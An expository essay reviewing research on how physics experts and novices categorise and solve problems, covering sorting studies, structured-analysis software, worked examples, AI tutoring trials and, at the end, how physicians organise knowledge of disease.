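Sorting doesn't show what people know about the problems in a pile. In the third study, Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices a list of 20 category names and three minutes on each to say everything they could about such problems and how to solve them. The researchers then rewrote the answers about inclined planes as rules of the form "if this, then do that".

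Both experts had rules for choosing a method. One expert said to use conservation of mechanical energy if the plane is smooth, and to consider the work done by friction if it isn't. The other said to set the sum of the forces to zero if nothing is accelerating, and to use Newton's second law if something is.

The two novices knew a lot about inclined planes. One mentioned the plane's angle, the block's mass and two kinds of friction. He also knew that it mattered whether the block was at rest or already moving, but he didn't say what to do in either case. The other novice's rules included "if pulley involved, then try to neglect it".

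This first novice also mentioned conservation of energy, but he put it after "if", as a condition. If a problem involved conservation of energy, and he knew the heights, he could work out the energies. Both experts had put it after "then", as a method for solving the problem. The novice could probably have stated the law correctly in an exam, but his answer included no way of recognizing when to use it.

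### A block dropped onto a spring

In the fourth study, two physicists who had often taught mechanics and two students who had earned an A in it read the 20 problems from the second study and thought aloud about the "basic approach" they would take to each one. The physicists nearly always named a law, and they usually agreed on which one. The students couldn't describe an approach at that level. They either said something very general, such as that they would work out what was happening and then look for formulas, or went straight to the equations.

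One of the problems concerned the maximum compression of a spring when a block falls onto it from a given height. One physicist commented on it as she read. When she came to the words "dropped" and "height", she thought of conservation of energy. She then knew to look for a definite state before and after, and to check that nothing, such as friction, took energy away. The starting state was the block at its original height. The final state was the point of maximum compression, where the block stops for an instant before the spring pushes it back up. She concluded that the potential energy at the top must equal the energy stored in the spring at the bottom.

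Suppose that the block has mass M and starts at height h above the spring, k is the stiffness of the spring, and y is the maximum compression. The block falls a total distance of h + y, so

M · g · (h + y) = ½ · k · y²

and therefore

y = (M · g/k) · (1 + √(1 + 2 · k · h/(M · g)))

The student read the whole problem before he said anything. The falling block made him think of gravity, and so of the equation F = M · g. The spring made him think of the equation for the force of a spring, which is F = k · y if one ignores the direction. Both equations contained F, so he set them equal to each other, which gives

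y = M · g/k

The student's answer is how far the spring would compress if someone gently lowered the block onto it and let it rest. A falling block is still moving when it reaches that point, so it compresses the spring further. For a two-kilogram block that falls 80 centimetres onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the physicist's method gives 20 centimetres (taking g as 10) and the student's gives 2 centimetres. The student's answer also doesn't depend on the height of the fall, which ought to be a warning sign, because it implies that a fall from a roof would compress the spring no more than a fall from a chair.

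Both of the student's equations are true, and his algebra is correct. His mistake was to treat the problem as one about two balanced forces, when the forces don't balance at the moment in question.

### The same words, but different inferences

"Before and after" and "no friction or other loss" are second-order features, which the physicist had to infer. She presumably knew to look for them because she was already considering conservation of energy. She typically named a possible law after reading only a fifth of a problem, then used the rest to confirm or reject it. This fits the idea that experts quickly guess a problem's category and build their representation around it.

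When the physicists explained what had led them to an approach, they often cited features of this kind. The students named things like friction, gravity, pulleys and ramps. The only feature both groups mentioned was the presence of a spring.

In a separate study, Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them decide how difficult each problem was. The graduate students circled fewer words, and the novices had circled nearly all of them too. This suggests that novices and experts notice much the same important words but draw different conclusions from them, although judging difficulty isn't quite the same as choosing a method.

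Some of these conclusions come from what a problem leaves out rather than from any particular word. In one problem, two wheels suddenly become coupled. One of the physicists seems to have inferred that no external forces were acting partly because the problem mentioned only the wheels. A novice needs to know that the absence of anything else matters and that it makes conservation of momentum useful, which underlining the word "wheels" would do little to teach.

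### Experts notice the surface too

Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked experts and novices whether they would solve two mechanics problems in similar ways. Experts relied mostly on deep structure, but did clearly worse when surface similarities interfered. Novices relied mostly on surface features, but could use deep structure under certain conditions.

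Experts may therefore have the same first impressions as everyone else but be better at getting past them. Gros (2024) describes a similar process in mathematics. People reading a word problem build a representation that depends partly on what they know about the everyday things in it. They can replace this with one closer to the problem's deep structure, but this takes effort. If the same is true in physics, that effort might help explain why the doctoral students took longer to sort their cards.

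Hardiman and colleagues also compared novices who had the same amount of experience but reasoned differently. Those who made more use of principles sorted more like experts and solved problems better. Differences in experience can't explain this, so it is useful evidence that sorting is related to skill. But it doesn't show that sorting by principle makes people better at solving problems, since more able students might do both. Dufresne, Gerace and colleagues tested this more directly by leading novices through an expert's analysis, which made the novices' judgments more like an expert's.

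Students can also do well without organising their knowledge as experts do. Wolf's *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (2012) describes a study by Ton de Jong and Monica Ferguson-Hessler in which 47 first-year students and four teachers sorted 65 pieces of knowledge about electricity and magnetism. Students who had done well in the course tended to group everything they needed for one standard type of problem, while the teachers grouped the same knowledge by principle. The good students' arrangement is probably more convenient for passing the exam, and the teachers' more useful for advanced work.

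### Attempts to repeat the first study

*An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) describes Henry Veldhuis's attempt in the 1980s to reproduce the result with 94 introductory students, five students at a more advanced level and 20 physics professors. Veldhuis prepared four sets of problems and gave each person one set. The first set imitated Chi and colleagues' original problems, and the second was a similar selection from the ends of textbook chapters. He could draw no conclusion from either set.

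The other two sets were designed more deliberately. One had 16 problems, one for each combination of four surface features and four laws. Springs appeared in one problem about forces, another about energy and so on, as did ramps, pulleys and other shared objects or terms. The last set had two surface features and two laws. With these, the professors did sort by principle, while the students' behaviour was "more complex" than sorting by surface features alone.

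Problems like these are a reasonable way to find out what people pay attention to, because sorting them by springs gives different piles from sorting them by energy. But the results are weak evidence of how often novices go wrong with ordinary homework, where a spring may be quite a good clue to the method.

Mason and Singh published a much larger study in 2011. They gave 25 problems each to 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors. Of the introductory students, 180 were taking a calculus-based course, mostly as future engineers, physicists or mathematicians. The others were taking algebra-based courses aimed mainly at students going into health professions. Chi no longer had most of the original problems, but Mason and Singh identified seven of them from the 1981 paper and included them in the set for one algebra-based class of 109.

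The table shows how many people in each group used each category at least once. A dash means Chi and colleagues did not list the category for that group.

| Category | 1981 undergraduates (8) | Algebra-based class, seven original problems (109) | Calculus-based class, new problems (180) | 1981 doctoral students (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50% | 19% | 18% | – |
| Pulleys | 38% | 16% | 2% | – |
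| Kinetic energy | 50% | 15% | 6% | – |
| Newton's laws | – | 18% | 38% | 75% |
| Energy principles | – | 31% | 73% | 75% |
| Motion in a line | – | 44% | 63% | 25% |
| Momentum principles | 25% | 11% | 64% | 75% |

Mason and Singh's students used the surface categories much less often than the undergraduates in 1981, and many used categories that only the doctoral students had used in the earlier study. Mason and Singh found this hard to explain, even allowing for the original study's small sample.

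Part of the difference may arise because Chi and colleagues listed only categories that at least two people in a group had used, so a dash can mean one person out of eight rather than none. If 18 per cent of students use Newton's laws as a category, a random group of eight will contain no more than one such student about 56 per cent of the time. For motion in a line, which 44 per cent used, the chance is about 7 per cent. These differences are less surprising than they look. The 73 per cent of calculus students who used energy principles are much harder to explain by chance, but they were sorting different problems.

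The results may also differ because the 1981 undergraduates were volunteers who may have forgotten some of their physics, whereas Mason and Singh's students were still taking the course. Another possible reason is that some of the new problems came with diagrams. Wolf and colleagues suggest that physics teaching may also have put more emphasis on principles in response to the original study. If so, the original result may now be harder to repeat.

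Someone can make a pile called "energy" and put only two of the eight energy problems in it, so the table does not show that the calculus students were as good as the doctoral students. Mason and Singh therefore also judged whether each problem was in a "good" category, which had to reflect the principles needed to solve it. On average, the calculus students placed 34 per cent of the problems in good categories, and the algebra students who sorted the same problems placed 19 per cent.

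The graduate students did better than the calculus students, but the two groups overlapped considerably. The professors outperformed the graduate students by a much larger margin. This complicates the original study's comparison, which used graduate students as its experts. Mason and Singh argue that calling all introductory students novices and all graduate students experts hides most of what is interesting about expertise.

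Their interviews also suggest that sorting can underestimate what students know. One student put a problem under "friction", although he knew that Newton's laws applied to it. He thought "force" was too vague a name because so many problems involve forces. A professor explained that the particular forces mattered for solving a problem but didn't determine whether two solutions were similar. The student may have known which law to use but had a different idea of what the categories were for.

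### Stackers and spreaders

Wolf and colleagues doubted that category names were a good basis for comparing people, because two people might each have a pile called "conservation of energy" with hardly any problems in common. They gave 50 problems to 18 physics professors and 23 students who had completed at least one semester of physics, and looked only at which problems each person grouped together.

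They represented each person's piles as a network, with the problems as points and a line between any two problems in the same pile. The distance between two people is the number of lines one would have to add or remove to turn one network into the other:

d = ½ · Σᵢ Σⱼ |Xᵢⱼ − Yᵢⱼ|

Here Xᵢⱼ is the number of piles in which the first person put problems i and j together, and Yᵢⱼ is the same for the second person. The sum is halved because it counts each pair twice. Suppose there are four problems: a force problem and an energy problem with ramps, and a force problem and an energy problem with springs. The first person sorts them into a ramp pile and a spring pile, and the second into a force pile and an energy pile. Turning the first arrangement into the second means removing two lines between problems and adding two others, so the distance is four.

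Wolf and colleagues then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the main ways in which people's arrangements varied. Two patterns accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation. The larger one distinguished stackers, who made a few large piles and often put a problem in more than one of them, from spreaders, who made many small piles. This pattern had little to do with expertise, and both groups included professors and students. The second pattern separated professors from students, with some overlap.

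This result may understate the importance of expertise relative to a person's preference for large piles, because large piles contain many more pairs and so count heavily in the measure. A professor who sorts 50 problems into five equal piles groups 225 pairs together. A second professor who uses the same five principles but divides each pile in half groups only 100, so the distance between them is 125, even though they agree about which law applies to every problem. With a measure that ignored such subdivisions, expertise might account for more of the variation.

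Even by this measure, professors and students differed as groups by more than chance would explain. Wolf then analysed many smaller selections from the 50 problems to find which problems brought out the difference. Some selections separated the groups sharply, while others did not separate them at all. As few as ten problems could be enough, provided they came from a wide range of chapters, called for different procedures and were fairly easy.

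Easy problems reveal expertise better than hard ones because experts are more likely to agree on how to classify them, whereas a hard problem can have several reasonable classifications. When Shih-Yin Lin and Chandralekha Singh asked six professors to sort quantum mechanics problems, the professors' groupings varied more than they had with introductory problems. The professors who judged the results sometimes preferred someone else's grouping to their own.

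Wolf and colleagues also say that most attempts to repeat the 1981 study fail, and that researchers don't publish these failures. Their evidence is an informal survey of colleagues, so it isn't clear how many attempts there have been or how good they were. Still, their claim is a reason to be cautious about the published studies, which may show a sharper contrast than the unpublished ones.

### Do novices have categories at all?

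Chi and colleagues assumed that the piles reflected schemas in long-term memory. On this view, a novice has schemas for "spring problems" and "falling bodies", much as a physicist has schemas for energy and momentum, and the novice's schemas lead to the wrong equations.

Andrea diSessa, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 1993 that novices' knowledge instead consists largely of small intuitions from everyday experience, which he called phenomenological primitives. One of these is that more effort produces a greater result, and more resistance a smaller one. When something blocks a vacuum cleaner's nozzle, the motor has less air to move, so it spins faster and makes a higher sound. Many people explain the sound in terms of effort and resistance, saying that the motor has to work harder. They put this answer together on the spot from an intuition that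 often works elsewhere, without needing a theory of vacuum cleaners.

If diSessa is right, a novice may have no fixed category of spring problems. A novice who is sorting problem cards notices the springs and groups those cards together, but might sort them differently on another day or if the wording were slightly different. Wolf and colleagues favour this view, and expect that anyone who sorted the same problems on two occasions would produce somewhat different piles.

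Chi and colleagues had people sort the cards twice, and the results were very similar. But the second sort came straight after the first and took only about 12 seconds per problem, and Chi and colleagues thought people probably didn't need to work out each problem again. The participants may largely have remembered their first piles, so the similarity is weak evidence that they would have sorted the cards the same way a month later.

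Chi and colleagues accepted that novices might have invented their categories during the task, but thought this less likely because similar categories kept appearing in different tasks. That is some evidence for stored categories. However, springs and ramps also kept appearing in the problems, so students with no stored category for either could still have noticed them each time.

Hardiman and colleagues found that novices can sometimes use deep structure. This fits diSessa's account well, since different situations could bring different intuitions to mind. But it doesn't rule out schemas, because a novice could have a weak schema for energy that only some problems activate. A better test would have the same novices sort the same problems several weeks apart, then sort versions with different objects but the same laws. None of the studies described here did this.

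The answer would affect teaching. If novices have stable but mistaken ideas, a teacher has to get them to give these up. If they have many intuitions that help in some situations and mislead in others, the teacher's job is more to show them where each applies. Wolf describes a shift among physics education researchers from the first view towards the second.

### The version of the claim that survives

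Professors group physics problems by principle more consistently than students do, and the difference is easiest to see when problems that look alike need different laws. This claim has held up better than the stronger one that experts see only principles and novices see only objects, which is no longer plausible. Surface features also mislead experts, many introductory students sort some problems by principle, and graduate students' groupings overlap with those of both introductory students and professors.

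The claim about second-order features is probably the most useful idea in the 1981 paper, because it describes what a novice would have to learn. It is harder to assess, though, because the evidence for it came from two physicists and two students. Veldhuis, Mason and Singh, and Wolf and colleagues all studied how people sort problems, so their results neither confirm nor contradict it.

Sorting by principle also doesn't guarantee the right answer. Mason and Singh's professors put some problems under the wrong law, and corrected themselves when asked to reconsider or to outline a solution. Mason and Singh compare this with an earlier study in which many of the physics professors said that a swinging pendulum has zero acceleration at its lowest point. A block moving back and forth on a spring does have zero acceleration at its midpoint, but a pendulum moves along a curve, so at its lowest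 point it is still accelerating towards the pivot. The professors had probably recognised a familiar type of problem and recalled a fact about it without checking that the fact applied. The physicist in the spring problem also began with a quick guess, but she then checked that nothing was taking energy away.

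## Leading novices through an expert's analysis

A novice who reads the word "spring" and turns to the spring equation has gone wrong before doing any algebra. A teacher could try to prevent this by having the novice choose a principle before looking for an equation. In the 1980s, physics researchers at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst wrote a computer program for this purpose, the Hierarchical Analysis Tool. They wanted to know whether students who had worked through enough problems in an expert's order would begin to represent new problems as an expert does.

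### Eight choices about a sliding block

In *Studying the Problem Solving Behavior of Experts and Novices in Physics*, Mestre and Gerace (1986) demonstrate the program on a short problem. A small block of mass M starts from rest at height h and slides along a frictionless track that is curved at first and then level. The task is to find the block's speed on the level part.

The first menu lists four options: Newton's second law or kinematics (the equations of motion), angular momentum, linear momentum, and work and energy. The student should choose work and energy. On the second menu, the student decides whether the system conserves mechanical energy, which it does because the track has no friction. On the third, the student identifies which kinds of the block's energy change between the start and the end. Its kinetic energy, which comes from motion, and its potential energy, which comes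 from height, both change.

The next four menus fill in the details. The block's kinetic energy comes from moving along rather than spinning, and the block has none at the start. Its potential energy comes from gravity rather than a spring, and it has none at the end. On the eighth menu, the student confirms that there are no other objects to consider. The program then displays the energy principle with these choices built in:

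W = E₂ − E₁, with W = 0, E₂ = ½ · M · v² and E₁ = M · g · y

Here W is the work done by forces such as friction, E₁ and E₂ are the mechanical energy at the start and the end, y is the starting height and v is the final speed. The student still has to replace y with h and rearrange, which gives v = √(2 · g · h).

The program thus makes a novice consider much the same second-order features that Chi and colleagues' physicist inferred on her own when she read about a block falling onto a spring.

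The menus don't show the novice whether the choices are right. A wrong choice produces equations that match the choice but don't solve the problem. Suppose a student is finding the final speed of a block that starts at rest, and treats its linear momentum as conserved. The equations then give a final speed of zero, which is absurd enough that most people would go back to the first menu. But a student who assumes that energy is conserved on a rough track gets a plausible speed that is too high.

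### Better sorting, but not better solutions

Mestre, Dufresne and colleagues (1988), in *Hierarchical Problem Solving as a Means of Promoting Expertise*, tested the program with 42 undergraduates who had earned at least a B in a first physics course. They divided the students into three groups of 14. Everyone solved the same 25 problems, five per one-hour session, over about three weeks.

One group used the Hierarchical Analysis Tool. The second used a database of 178 textbook equations, which students could narrow down by problem type ("inclined plane"), variable ("mass") or physics term ("momentum"). Mestre and colleagues designed this database to suit the way novices already work. The third group solved the problems as they would homework, with their textbook available.

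All the students took two tests before and after the sessions. In the first test, they read a model problem and two others, then picked which of the two they would solve most like the model. Only one shared the model's principle. In the hardest of the 20 items, the wrong problem looked like the model and the right one did not. In the easiest, the right problem matched the model in both appearance and principle. The second test was like a final exam, with four problems that needed one principle and three that needed two.

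| Group | Chose by principle, before | Chose by principle, after | Exam score, before | Exam score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Analysis Tool | 56% | 66% | 29% | 41% |
| Equation database | 61% | 61% | 36% | 45% |
| Textbook | 62% | 58% | 32% | 44% |

The first score needs some interpretation, because someone who goes purely by appearance doesn't score zero. That person gets all the hardest items wrong, all the easiest right and about half of the others, which comes to 50 per cent. If a student judges a share p of the items by principle and the rest by appearance, the expected score s is

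s = p + ½ · (1 − p), so p = 2s − 1

On this rough model, the students with the tool increased their use of principles from 12 to 32 per cent of the items. That is a respectable change for five hours' work, but they still judged about two thirds of the items by appearance.

The tool group also started with the lowest score, so some of its gain may have been recovery from a poor first test. This is less worrying because the group gained most, 17 percentage points, on the hardest items, where appearance is misleading, and because the researchers found the same kind of shift in later experiments.

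Exam scores rose by roughly ten percentage points in all three groups, mainly on problems that needed only one principle. The textbook group improved slightly more than the tool group. The results showed no advantage for the tool, although with 14 students per group and large differences between individuals, the trial could have missed a small one.

This may be because the students spent much of their time practising wrong analyses. Their keystroke records show that they completed an appropriate one on fewer than half of the 25 problems. Mestre and colleagues blamed the lack of feedback, which left students unable to tell whether they were using the tool properly, and the short training, since five hours is very little time to reorganise what one knows about mechanics.

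The tool may also have given students too little practice at writing equations, even if they made all eight choices correctly. Students with a textbook had to get from the problem to the equations themselves, as they would in the exam. Students with the tool chose a principle and did the algebra at the end, but the program wrote the equations in between.

The improvement in judging similarity is easier to explain. Each analysis began with a choice among the same few principles, so even someone who often chose badly could learn that the principle was the first thing to decide. Mestre and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

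### When the analysis is correct

Dufresne, Gerace and colleagues reported three further experiments in *Constraining novices to perform expert-like problem analyses* (1992). The first again found that novices who had gone through structured analyses judged the similarity of solutions more like experts. The second traced this change to greater attention to deep structure. In the third, unlike in the 1988 trial, the analyses could also improve the novices' problem solving.

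The better result most likely came from students getting the analysis right. In *Promoting skilled problem‐solving behavior among beginning physics students*, Mestre, Dufresne and colleagues (1993) found that novices who succeeded at the analyses improved more at solving problems than novices who directed their own work. The 1988 result may therefore show only that practising a faulty analysis doesn't help. But as with sorting by principle, some of the advantage may have come from the successful students being abler rather than from the method.

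Joan Heller and Fred Reif had already tried a more closely supervised kind of analysis in *Prescribing effective human problem-solving processes* (1984). They gave problems about forces to 24 students from a second-term physics course. One group followed a detailed procedure in which they identified the objects and moments that mattered, described how each object moved, drew the forces on it, and checked that the motion and the forces agreed. A second group had only brief hints like those in textbooks, and a third had no guidance. Heller and Reif scored the students' descriptions of motion, descriptions of forces, equations and final answers. The group with the detailed procedure beat the unguided group on all four measures and beat the group with hints on three.

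The last step of the procedure provides some of the feedback the Massachusetts program lacked. Suppose a student draws the ladder from the first section with friction at its foot but forgets the push of the wall at the top. Friction is then the only horizontal force in the drawing, so the ladder should be accelerating sideways. The student knows the ladder is at rest and can conclude, without being told, that a force is missing.

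Heller and Reif mainly wanted to know whether good descriptions lead to good solutions, so they made sure students followed the directions. Their result is weaker evidence about whether the students would keep drawing the diagrams once nobody required it. Gerace describes an attempt to make the habit last in a large mechanics course, where teachers required a qualitative analysis before each solution and gave marks for it in homework and exams. In 1992 the early results looked promising, at least in convincing students that principles were important.

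Software can also check each step as a student works. VanLehn, Schulze and colleagues built Andes, a tutoring system that replaced only the pencil and paper students used for physics homework, leaving the problems and textbook the same. Andes marked each entry right or wrong and offered hints, and its developers report that students learned significantly more.

Danielson, Bender and colleagues found similar evidence in veterinary medicine. They studied a program that had students list all the relevant data in a case before attempting a diagnosis. The 173 students who used it did better in their final exam than 334 who didn't. Danielson and colleagues think this was partly due to the order of work, along with the chance to compare one's own solution with an expert's. But one of the two groups that used the program also had it for homework, and both discussed cases in sessions based on it,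 so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from making the list first.

### Learning by comparing problems

The Hierarchical Analysis Tool gives novices an expert's categories ready-made. A teacher could instead give them several problems with the same deep structure and let them work out what the problems have in common.

The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied this with a medical puzzle. A doctor has to destroy a patient's tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would leave the tumour unharmed. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress but can't send his whole army down one road because the roads are mined. He divides the army into small groups, which arrive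 along different roads at the same time.

About 10 per cent of people solved the puzzle without the story. About 30 per cent solved it after reading the story, and about 75 per cent did once they were told that the story might help. So most people could use the general's idea, but many didn't notice that it was relevant.

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak tried to make people notice that a story they had read could help them solve a puzzle. Adding a diagram or a statement of the general principle to a single story made little difference. Reading two stories with the same solution and describing how they were alike worked better, and people who described the shared idea well were much more likely to solve the puzzle. Stating the principle also helped considerably when people read two stories. Someone explaining a principle to a novice may therefore need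 to give at least two different examples of it.

In *Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories*, Denise Cummins applied the same idea to textbook problems, investigating how comparing them helps people form categories. Micah Goldwater and Dedre Gentner's *On the acquisition of abstract knowledge* (2015) used causal patterns such as feedback loops, which occur in fields as different as economics and biology. People who read an explicit account of a pattern and also compared two examples of it became more likely to group new cases by causal pattern than by subject.

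The order of comparison and explanation also seems to matter. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) reviewed 57 experiments and found that comparison worked best when the teacher stated the principle afterwards. *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011) tested this with adolescents learning physics. One group heard the formula for density and then practised it on a set of cases, including buses carrying different numbers of clowns. The other group had to invent a measure of how crowded the buses were, and heard the formula only later. Both groups became equally good at using the formula in word problems, but those who had invented a measure better understood the ratio behind it and more often used a ratio in a different topic, such as the stiffness of a spring.

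The students who heard the formula first could get the right answers without asking what the cases had in common. An ordinary word-problem test would have shown no difference between the two groups.

Not every exercise designed to direct attention to deep structure works. *Schema Induction through Evaluation and Correction* (Estey, 2015) tested one in which learners, instead of solving word problems, decide whether each contains enough information, too little, or something irrelevant, and then choose how to correct it. People recruited online learned basic probability either through this exercise or by solving problems. Among the 176 people in the analysis, those who had corrected problems averaged 7.73 out of 12 in the final test, and those who had solved them averaged 7.56. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.8 to 1.1 questions, so a large benefit is unlikely.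 The correcting exercise also took about 18 minutes, compared with about nine for solving problems.

Both groups had read feedback on their answers that explained how to solve the problems, and Estey thinks this may have made the exercise redundant. The learners also considered one problem at a time, so the result isn't evidence against comparing problems. It does show that an exercise can require people to think about which information matters and still teach them no more than ordinary practice.

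### Worked examples and when they stop helping

A worked example is a problem with its full solution. According to John Sweller's cognitive load theory, beginners learn little from solving problems because the search for an answer uses up their working memory. A worked example removes that search, so beginners can attend to how each step follows from the last.

Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) combined 55 studies in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied worked examples would do better than about 68 per cent of those who didn't.

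An expert's solution can leave out what a novice most needs. Mestre and Gerace observe that when a physicist solves a problem for a novice, the solution is usually clear or elegant but bears little resemblance to how the physicist found it. The novice may see that the first line is an energy equation without learning why the physicist thought of energy.

Some students work out the reasons for themselves. In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues asked students to think aloud while they studied worked examples in mechanics. Those who later solved problems well had explained the steps to themselves, connected them with principles, and noticed when they didn't understand something. The weaker students had explained less and more often believed that they understood. Good students may just be better at both explaining and solving problems, but experiments that prompt people to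 explain have also found a benefit. In *Inducing Self-Explanation* (2018), Bisra, Liu and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations across 69 comparisons.

Barbieri and colleagues, however, found that worked examples in mathematics helped less when they came with prompts to explain. The two reviews made different comparisons. Bisra and colleagues compared learners who had prompts with learners who didn't, across many subjects and kinds of material. Barbieri and colleagues compared mathematics studies that used prompts with others that didn't, and these may have differed in other ways. Still, a prompt could do harm, because a student who can't explain a step may invent a wrong reason or spend time on a question that the example had already answered.

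Instruction that helps beginners can hold back more advanced learners, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already has a schema for energy problems gains little from reading each step and has to reconcile the explanation with their own method. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 studies of this effect in *A cornerstone of adaptivity*. Learners with little prior knowledge did about 0.51 standard deviations better with more assistance, while those with more prior knowledge did about 0.43 standard deviations better with less.

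"More prior knowledge" often means only a few more lessons, so a learner can outgrow a form of help quite quickly. A fixed series of menus can't adjust to this, and would take a student through all eight choices on the twenty-fifth sliding-block problem as well as the first.

### AI tutors that guide instead of answering

A language model can check each step and give less help as a student improves. Two trials published in 2025 tested students after working with such a tutor, and the results were very different.

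In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues studied 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a class that used active teaching methods. Instructors wrote the sequence of questions and gave the tutor full solutions, and the tutor took students through one step at a time. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, in less time. But the tests came straight after each lesson, so they don't show how much students would have remembered a month later.

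Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, had nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hinting version by 127 per cent. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the hinting version scored about the same as those who had practised without AI, and those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower.

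The hints evidently prevented the harm that the ordinary chatbot did. But the students who had more than doubled their practice scores were no better at mathematics afterwards than students who had never had the tutor, so their gains in practice were borrowed, in this report's sense of the word.

The Harvard tutor taught new material through a planned lesson, while the Turkish tutor helped with exercises on material that a teacher had just covered. The comparison groups also differed, so the two trials don't contradict each other. But the Turkish trial shows why a student's success with a tutor is poor evidence of what the student can do alone. Both trials used models now several generations old. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but it could still do the part of the work that the student needed to practise.

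### Naming a principle and applying it

A novice can learn fairly quickly to talk about principles. Docktor, Mestre and Ross (2012), in *Impact of a short intervention on novices' categorization criteria*, showed pairs of problems to students finishing an algebra-based mechanics course and asked whether the problems in each pair had similar solutions. Some students learned only whether they were right. Others also read an explanation that connected the features of each problem with the principle needed to solve it. Those who read the explanations began to cite principles as reasons for their answers, while the others mostly cited the quantities in the problem. *Teaching problem categorization using computer-based feedback* (2013) reports the same difference.

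But Docktor and colleagues also found that students did poorly on the task itself, and concluded that beginners still find it hard to judge whether a principle is appropriate. A student can thus give reasons that sound more like an expert's and still get many answers wrong, so a teacher who listened only for the word "energy" would overestimate how much the student had learned.

The sliding block shows what is missing. Suppose that when it reaches the level part of the track at speed v, it hits a second block of the same mass and sticks to it. How fast do the two blocks move off together? A student who has learned to think of energy might write

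½ · M · v² = ½ · (2M) · u²

where u is their shared speed, and conclude that u is about 0.71v. But the collision turns some of the kinetic energy into heat, so kinetic energy isn't conserved here. Momentum is, because no outside horizontal force acts on the pair:

M · v = 2M · u

This gives u = 0.5v. The student correctly used conservation of energy for the slide but should not have used it for the collision that followed. Mestre and Gerace use a collision like this to show when a student would have to return to the first menu and choose linear momentum. The program allows that second choice, but the student has to realise it is necessary.

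Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (2002), in *Situational Knowledge in Physics*, suggest that learning general methods for analysing problems doesn't help students much. Students need to know how particular features matter in a particular field, such as what it means for energy when two objects stick together. They also point out that novices have difficulty following an expert who explains deep features, so this knowledge is hard to pass on by explanation alone.

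Knowledge that a student has used correctly may not carry over to a new setting. Gerace gives the example of students who learn that the power of a variable is the small number to its upper right, as in x². When they see sin²x, where the small number comes before the x, they don't recognise the 2 as a power. They can still repeat the rule and would probably pass a test that used only x² and x³.

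## How physicians organise knowledge of disease

A student can solve most of the problems in a first mechanics course with a handful of laws. Medicine also has general principles, such as how the heart pumps blood and how the body reacts to bacteria, but a physician has to work out which of a very large number of diseases is causing a patient's complaints.

In the 1970s, many researchers expected the best diagnosticians to have a better method of reasoning. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka looked for it by comparing outstanding physicians with average ones. *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1996) summarises their findings. The two groups formed a first hypothesis equally early, considered about the same number of hypotheses and uncovered about the same number of critical findings. Even students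 who had not yet worked with patients formed hypotheses early, but experts' hypotheses were better. De Groot had found much the same about chess masters and their moves.

A physician's first few hypotheses matter a great deal to the final diagnosis. Custers and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Howard Barrows and others in which physicians who had the correct diagnosis among their initial ideas almost always settled on it. Those who didn't think of it early missed it in about six cases out of seven. Researchers therefore began to ask how physicians store their knowledge of diseases and why the right disease comes to mind.

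### One patient, seen by three people

Suppose a 25-year-old man comes to hospital with a fever and chills. He says he lost the sight in one eye for a few minutes that morning. He has needle marks inside his elbow, and his heart makes an extra sound after each beat, a murmur he didn't have a year ago. He has endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. The infection is on his aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart.

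A fourth-year medical student who has studied physiology but met few patients explains the findings one at a time. A needle carried bacteria into a vein, and the blood took them to the heart, where they settled on the valve. The infection damaged the valve, so some blood leaks back after each beat and makes the murmur. A clump of bacteria and clotted blood broke off and briefly blocked an artery to the eye. All of this is correct, but the student has to work out each link and keep it in mind while working out the next.

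A junior doctor thinks of "sepsis", "aortic insufficiency" and "embolism". Each term stands for several of the student's steps, and only a few diseases cause all three conditions. The doctor may not use the needle marks until the end, to confirm the diagnosis.

An experienced physician knows that people who inject drugs are prone to endocarditis. She may suspect it as soon as she sees needle marks and a fever on the temperature chart, and then listen for a murmur because she expects one. She may also remember a similar patient from last winter.

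*On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) proposes that physicians' knowledge of disease develops in stages. Students first build causal networks, which link a disease to its effects through detailed biology. As they use this knowledge on patients, they group it under a few higher-level concepts, a process called encapsulation. With more experience, they organise what they know into illness scripts, which describe how a disease typically arises and presents. They then remember each patient as a filled-in copy of a script, which they can compare with new patients. Physicians keep the earlier kinds of knowledge and can return to them when a case fits no script.

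The idea of an illness script comes from Paul Feltovich and Howard Barrows, who divided it into three parts in 1984.

| Part | What it contains | In the endocarditis case |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling conditions | Background that makes the disease more or less likely | Young man who injects drugs |
| Fault | What goes wrong in the body | Infection damages the aortic valve |
| Consequences | Complaints, signs and symptoms | Fever, chills, new murmur, brief loss of sight |

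An enabling condition doesn't have to cause the patient's disease. Being male and over 40, for example, makes a heart attack more likely but isn't the reason a particular man has one.

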